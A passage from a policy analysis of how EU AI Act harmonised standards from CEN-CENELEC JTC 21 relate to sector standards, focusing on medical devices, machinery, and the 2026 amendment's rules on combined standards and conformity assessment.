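These findings show that the worries are real, but not how common they are or whether general standards cause them. The sample is small, and it includes the defence company Helsing, although the Act excludes purely military systems. Nobody had a finished AI Act standard to try out, and the study did not compare general standards with sectoral ones. The authors also have interests of their own. Kilian runs CertifAI, which tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI Association; Ebel also works for CertifAI, and Jäck works for the General Catalyst Institute. Their recommendations include later deadlines, financial support, implementation guidelines and easier access to the committees. Replacing general standards with sectoral ones is not among their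 main headings.

The EU has since postponed the rules, but companies may still have too little time. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study on the OECD's website, estimates that a company needs six to twelve months to implement a single standard. Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework is due only about seven months before the rules for recruitment tools take effect, and a small firm will have to implement several other standards at the same time. The tight schedule is mostly the result of JTC 21's delays, and writing a separate set of standards for every sector would hardly have been quicker.

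The argument for general standards is that they give small firms guidance and a single rulebook. On guidance, Amirifar and Collot promise that the standards will help manufacturers adapt common solutions to their own systems. How much that helps will depend on how specific the guidance is. A worked example of how to choose metrics for a recruitment tool could save a start-up weeks, but a reminder to consider the tool's intended purpose would not save it any time.

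A company that sells to several sectors benefits from a single rulebook because it can reuse its procedures and much of its documentation. Small firms can also influence the rules more easily, because they can follow one committee instead of a dozen. But a start-up that makes only recruitment software gets little from rules that also fit hospitals. It would probably save more if a committee worked out what the requirements mean for hiring, because it and its competitors would not each have to pay for the same analysis.

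## How were sector committees meant to build on the general standards?

JTC 21 expected sector committees to use its general standards as a base and add only what was specific to their products. The medical device committees, for example, would not need their own method for managing AI risk, but they could say how to test a tumour detector. By December 2026 there was little public sign of such standards, partly because JTC 21 had finished only one of the general ones. Device makers meanwhile complained that they had to comply with two sets of rules. In July 2026 Parliament and Council told the Commission to request standards that would help companies meet both.

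### The division of labour

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 set out the arrangement on one slide in February 2024. Sector standards were to "build upon horizontal standards" and "only add sector or technology specifics". They could "reference, integrate, adopt or adapt" the general standards, and should also keep to the terms and requirements of their own sector's law. JTC 21 would consider the AI terms and methods that sectors already used and aim for common approaches "as far as possible".

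These principles can conflict. If medical device law and a JTC 21 standard use the same word differently, a medical committee should both follow the law and build on the standard. The slide does not specify which takes priority. JTC 21 cannot settle the conflict alone, because CEN-CENELEC's 2022 business plan gives it only an advisory role towards other committees.

The slide also doesn't explain how the four ways of using a general standard differ, although the choice affects the presumption of conformity. If a medical standard only referred to JTC 21's risk standard, and the rule on cross-references in the European Commission's request, M/613, applied to it, the manufacturer would have to use both documents. Integrating the text would give the manufacturer a single document, but the medical committee would have to revise it whenever JTC 21 changed the original. Adapting the text would fit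 the sector best, but the Commission would have to check that the altered version still covered the Act's requirements.

### What became of the links to other committees

The business plan said JTC 21 should guide the sector committees it listed, and recommended a "resource-based plan" for setting up and maintaining links with them. JTC 21 does not appear to have published such a plan, or any guidance written for a particular committee.

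The plan names only the committees for electrical medical equipment and health informatics. It omits CEN-CENELEC JTC 3, which is responsible for the main European standards on quality and risk management for medical devices, according to the European Commission's *CEN-CENELEC Technical Committees / Bodies for healthcare standards, and their harmonised standards* (2024). These standards overlap more directly with JTC 21's work than most standards on medical equipment do.

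In 2023 JTC 21 had a task group on horizontal and sectoral work. The February 2024 principles may have come from this group, though nothing in the slides confirms this. Another idea was "trustworthiness application profiles", which would tailor the general trustworthiness requirements to particular applications. A profile for tumour detectors might specify which error rates to report and how many scans to test. Such profiles would supply much of the detail that the general standards leave to providers.

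Neither the task group nor the profiles seem to have led to a published standard. ETUC's newsletters of May 2024 and December 2025 go through JTC 21's working groups one by one and mention neither. *Standards as a pathway to AI Act compliance and beyond*, by the committee's chair (Hallensleben, 2026), lists five working groups, none of them for sector work. Work may still be going on in private.

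The joint cybersecurity group has achieved more, producing the draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. JTC 21's partners in the group are CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity committee, the telecoms standards body ETSI and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. But these partners specialise in security across many industries, so the group's success is weak evidence that JTC 21 can work with a committee for one industry.

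Some of JTC 21's work addresses specific sectors. A document listed by iTeh Standards reviews conformity assessment methods from a general and an industry-specific perspective. In December 2025, ETUC reported work on guidance for applying risk management in critical digital infrastructure. Neither project gives a sector committee a finished set of AI requirements to adopt.

JTC 21's chair has looked for sector detail outside the committee. In a May 2025 talk, Hallensleben (2025) described an initiative at the company Resaro to bring industry groups together to develop "vertical, mission-specific quality metrics". These would help determine when an AI system is "good enough" to go live. The maker of a tumour detector, for example, has to decide this when it sets a limit on missed tumours. Such metrics could inform a later standard, but they would not provide a presumption of conformity by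 themselves.

Other committees have also continued their own AI work. In February 2026 the international committee for road vehicles was considering two proposals on AI safety, one for general requirements and one for "definitions and concepts", according to ISO's list of new projects (2026). It is unclear from the titles whether the committee plans to use the existing international AI vocabulary. If it writes a competing one, it will recreate the problem that JTC 21 wanted its general standards to prevent.

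### The legal duty to be consistent

Article 40(2) of the AI Act requires the standards to be consistent with those for products covered by the laws in Annex I. The Commission repeats this in M/613 and adds that the standards must be consistent with "existing and future standards" in the relevant sectors. It also asks CEN and CENELEC to take account of ETSI's work on possible specifications for particular sectors.

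JTC 21's principles give sector committees most of the work of keeping the standards consistent, while M/613 places that duty on the AI standards. M/613 also requires the AI standards to use shared terms and not to contradict the Act's definitions, but it does not bind a medical committee working under a different request. The lack of a plan for liaisons matters because CEN and CENELEC cannot guarantee consistency with future standards unless their committees keep talking to each other.

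JTC 21 made some effort to align its work with sector standards. In May 2024, according to ETUC, its risk management group expected to draw on ISO's medical device standards. The later draft borrowed from one of them.

Two standards can be consistent on every point and still duplicate work by making a manufacturer record the same analysis twice. The Commission's answer in M/613 is that the AI standards should complement the sector ones, because the Act covers different aspects of a product's hazards from the sector laws. Whether they do can only be judged sector by sector.

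### Medical devices as a test

The maker of a tumour detector will usually already follow EN ISO 13485 for quality management and EN ISO 14971 for risk management. The AI Act adds EN 18286 on quality and, once it is finished, prEN 18228 on risk. Each overlaps heavily with its medical counterpart.

In M/613 the Commission defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as does ISO 14971. The difference is in what counts as harm. ISO 14971 covers injury and damage to health, property or the environment, but under the AI Act the manufacturer must also consider fundamental rights, including protection from discrimination.

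The detector in the earlier example missed 5 of 100 tumours, within its maker's limit of 10%. Suppose it missed 2 of 80 tumours in patients from a larger group (2.5%) and 3 of 20 in patients from a smaller group (15%). The detector passes on the overall figure, but patients in the smaller group may be getting much worse care. With only 20 tumours in that group, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, so the maker needs more data to tell whether the detector works less well for them.

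A careful manufacturer might also find this problem under medical device rules, since a missed tumour harms any patient's health. The AI Act gives manufacturers a separate reason to look for differences between groups and to check whether their training data caused them.

The company could keep a single risk file under its ISO 14971 process, adding hazards such as unrepresentative data and extending its idea of harm to cover discrimination. It could then use one set of test results to support its claims under both laws. According to Recital 37 of the European Union's 2026 amendment, Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) of the Act let companies add AI-specific risks to their existing risk and quality systems.

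The company would still have to work out how the clauses of four standards fit together. A combined standard could do this once for every device maker, by showing which clauses satisfy medical device law, which satisfy the AI Act and which satisfy both. Writing it would take people who understand clinical evidence and people who understand AI and fundamental rights. They would also have to agree on what to do when a system's overall error rate is acceptable but the gap in error rates between groups is not.

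Under the amended Article 43, the outside body that assesses a device under medical device law already covers the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment. The amendment also introduces codes that show which product laws and AI technologies a body is competent to assess. A body that checks tumour detectors might therefore need one code for medical devices and another for image-processing systems.

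### The case for leaving AI to the sectors

Medical technology companies wanted to go further and have one set of rules for their products. "We fought for a single, coherent framework, and we did not get it", MedTech Europe wrote in its *MedTech Monthly* (2026) in May, after Parliament and Council agreed to keep medical devices under the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The trade association said it would keep arguing for a single framework during the revision of the medical device laws. The law firm Morgan Lewis also noted in *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) that "dual compliance is still a reality".

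Some medical standards experts think that most of the requirements needed for AI medical devices already exist. A March 2025 presentation to IMDRF, an international forum of medical device regulators, used the IEC's medical equipment committee, TC 62, as its example. It argued that the existing requirements "are already sufficient" and only need guidance on how to apply them to AI. For instance, the regulators' principles already call for risk management and for devices that keep working under stress, which resembles the AI Act's robustness requirement.

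The sector also has far more experience. TC 62 has existed since 1967 and has more than 1,800 experts and 300 publications. In February 2026, Hallensleben put the number of experts working directly in JTC 21 at about 200, with more than 1,000 at national level. These figures overstate TC 62's advantage, because it is a worldwide committee and covers much more than AI, but JTC 21 itself said it was short of people who knew particular sectors.

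The presentation also shows where experience with medical devices may not be enough. It raises the question of what a "clear" acceptance criterion means when a system's behaviour is probabilistic. According to the presentation, medical research includes fewer studies on women and people in low-income countries, and an AI device can inherit this bias by following the existing guidelines for evaluating medical software. A manufacturer could follow its sector's rules and still build a detector that works less well for some patients. This is a good argument for adding AI requirements, but it does not show which committee should write them.

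JTC 21 does not seem to have answered the medical companies directly. In recital 37, the legislators reply that the Act addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and complements product law "without duplicating" it. That is fair for the bias rules, but less so for quality management, where much of the work is the same under both laws.

Groups representing doctors and consumers supported keeping the AI Act's rules for medical devices. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, argued that Article 8(2) already simplifies compliance and that companies need more guidance and stable laws. Consumer organisation BEUC's *Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026) recommended keeping medical devices in Section A of Annex I, the part of the Act's product list where the high-risk requirements apply directly.

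### What the 2026 amendment changed

For machinery, Parliament and Council largely accepted the sector-first argument. They acknowledged in recital 42 that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps", and cited the specific nature of the sector. They moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must provide protection consistent with the AI Act's and apply by 2 August 2028.

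If JTC 21's general standards are ready in time, machine manufacturers can still use them as a stopgap. Until the Commission cites AI standards or adopts its own specifications under the Machinery Regulation, following the AI Act standards can give a manufacturer a presumption of conformity with the machinery rules on AI.

| | Medical devices | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Law containing the AI requirements | AI Act, alongside the medical device laws | Machinery Regulation, once the Commission adds them |
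| Standards giving a presumption on those requirements | AI Act standards, and possibly combined ones later | AI Act standards at first, then machinery standards |
| Commission's next legal task | Specify which AI Act duties can be limited, by 2 August 2027 | Add requirements that apply by 2 August 2028 |

Medical devices stayed in Section A, but the new Article 2(13) may ease their makers' duties. It allows the Commission to limit particular duties where sector law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, provided this does not reduce the AI Act's overall protection. The Commission must specify the systems and duties concerned in delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block.

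Quality management looks like an easier candidate for this than data governance, because medical device makers already have extensive quality systems, while their rules may not fully cover bias in training data. Until the Commission decides, device makers cannot be sure which AI Act standards they will need. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to integrate the two sets of requirements.

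The amendment comes closest to JTC 21's original plan in its rules on combined standards, which keep the idea of sector standards built on a general base but make the Commission responsible for starting the work. Article 40(2) now obliges the Commission to ask European standards bodies, "without undue delay", for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I together. According to recital 21, these documents should build on the harmonised standards already cited under both.

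As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have issued this request. Even if it had, the standards bodies would have little to build on, because EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard cited so far. They could start by combining it with EN ISO 13485, but a combined risk standard would have to wait for prEN 18228. If work on the combined quality standard started in January 2027 and took 21 months, as EN 18286 did, it would finish in October 2028, two months after the rules for medical devices start to apply.

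Delays to the general standards could also make it harder for some manufacturers to bring products to market. Certain product laws let a company assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a company whose product contains high-risk AI can use this option only if it also follows harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. A gap in JTC 21's programme could therefore force the company to pay for an outside assessment, even if its sector's own standards are complete.

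The maker of a recruitment tool gains nothing from the new combined standards, because Article 40(2) links the AI Act only to the product laws in Annex I.
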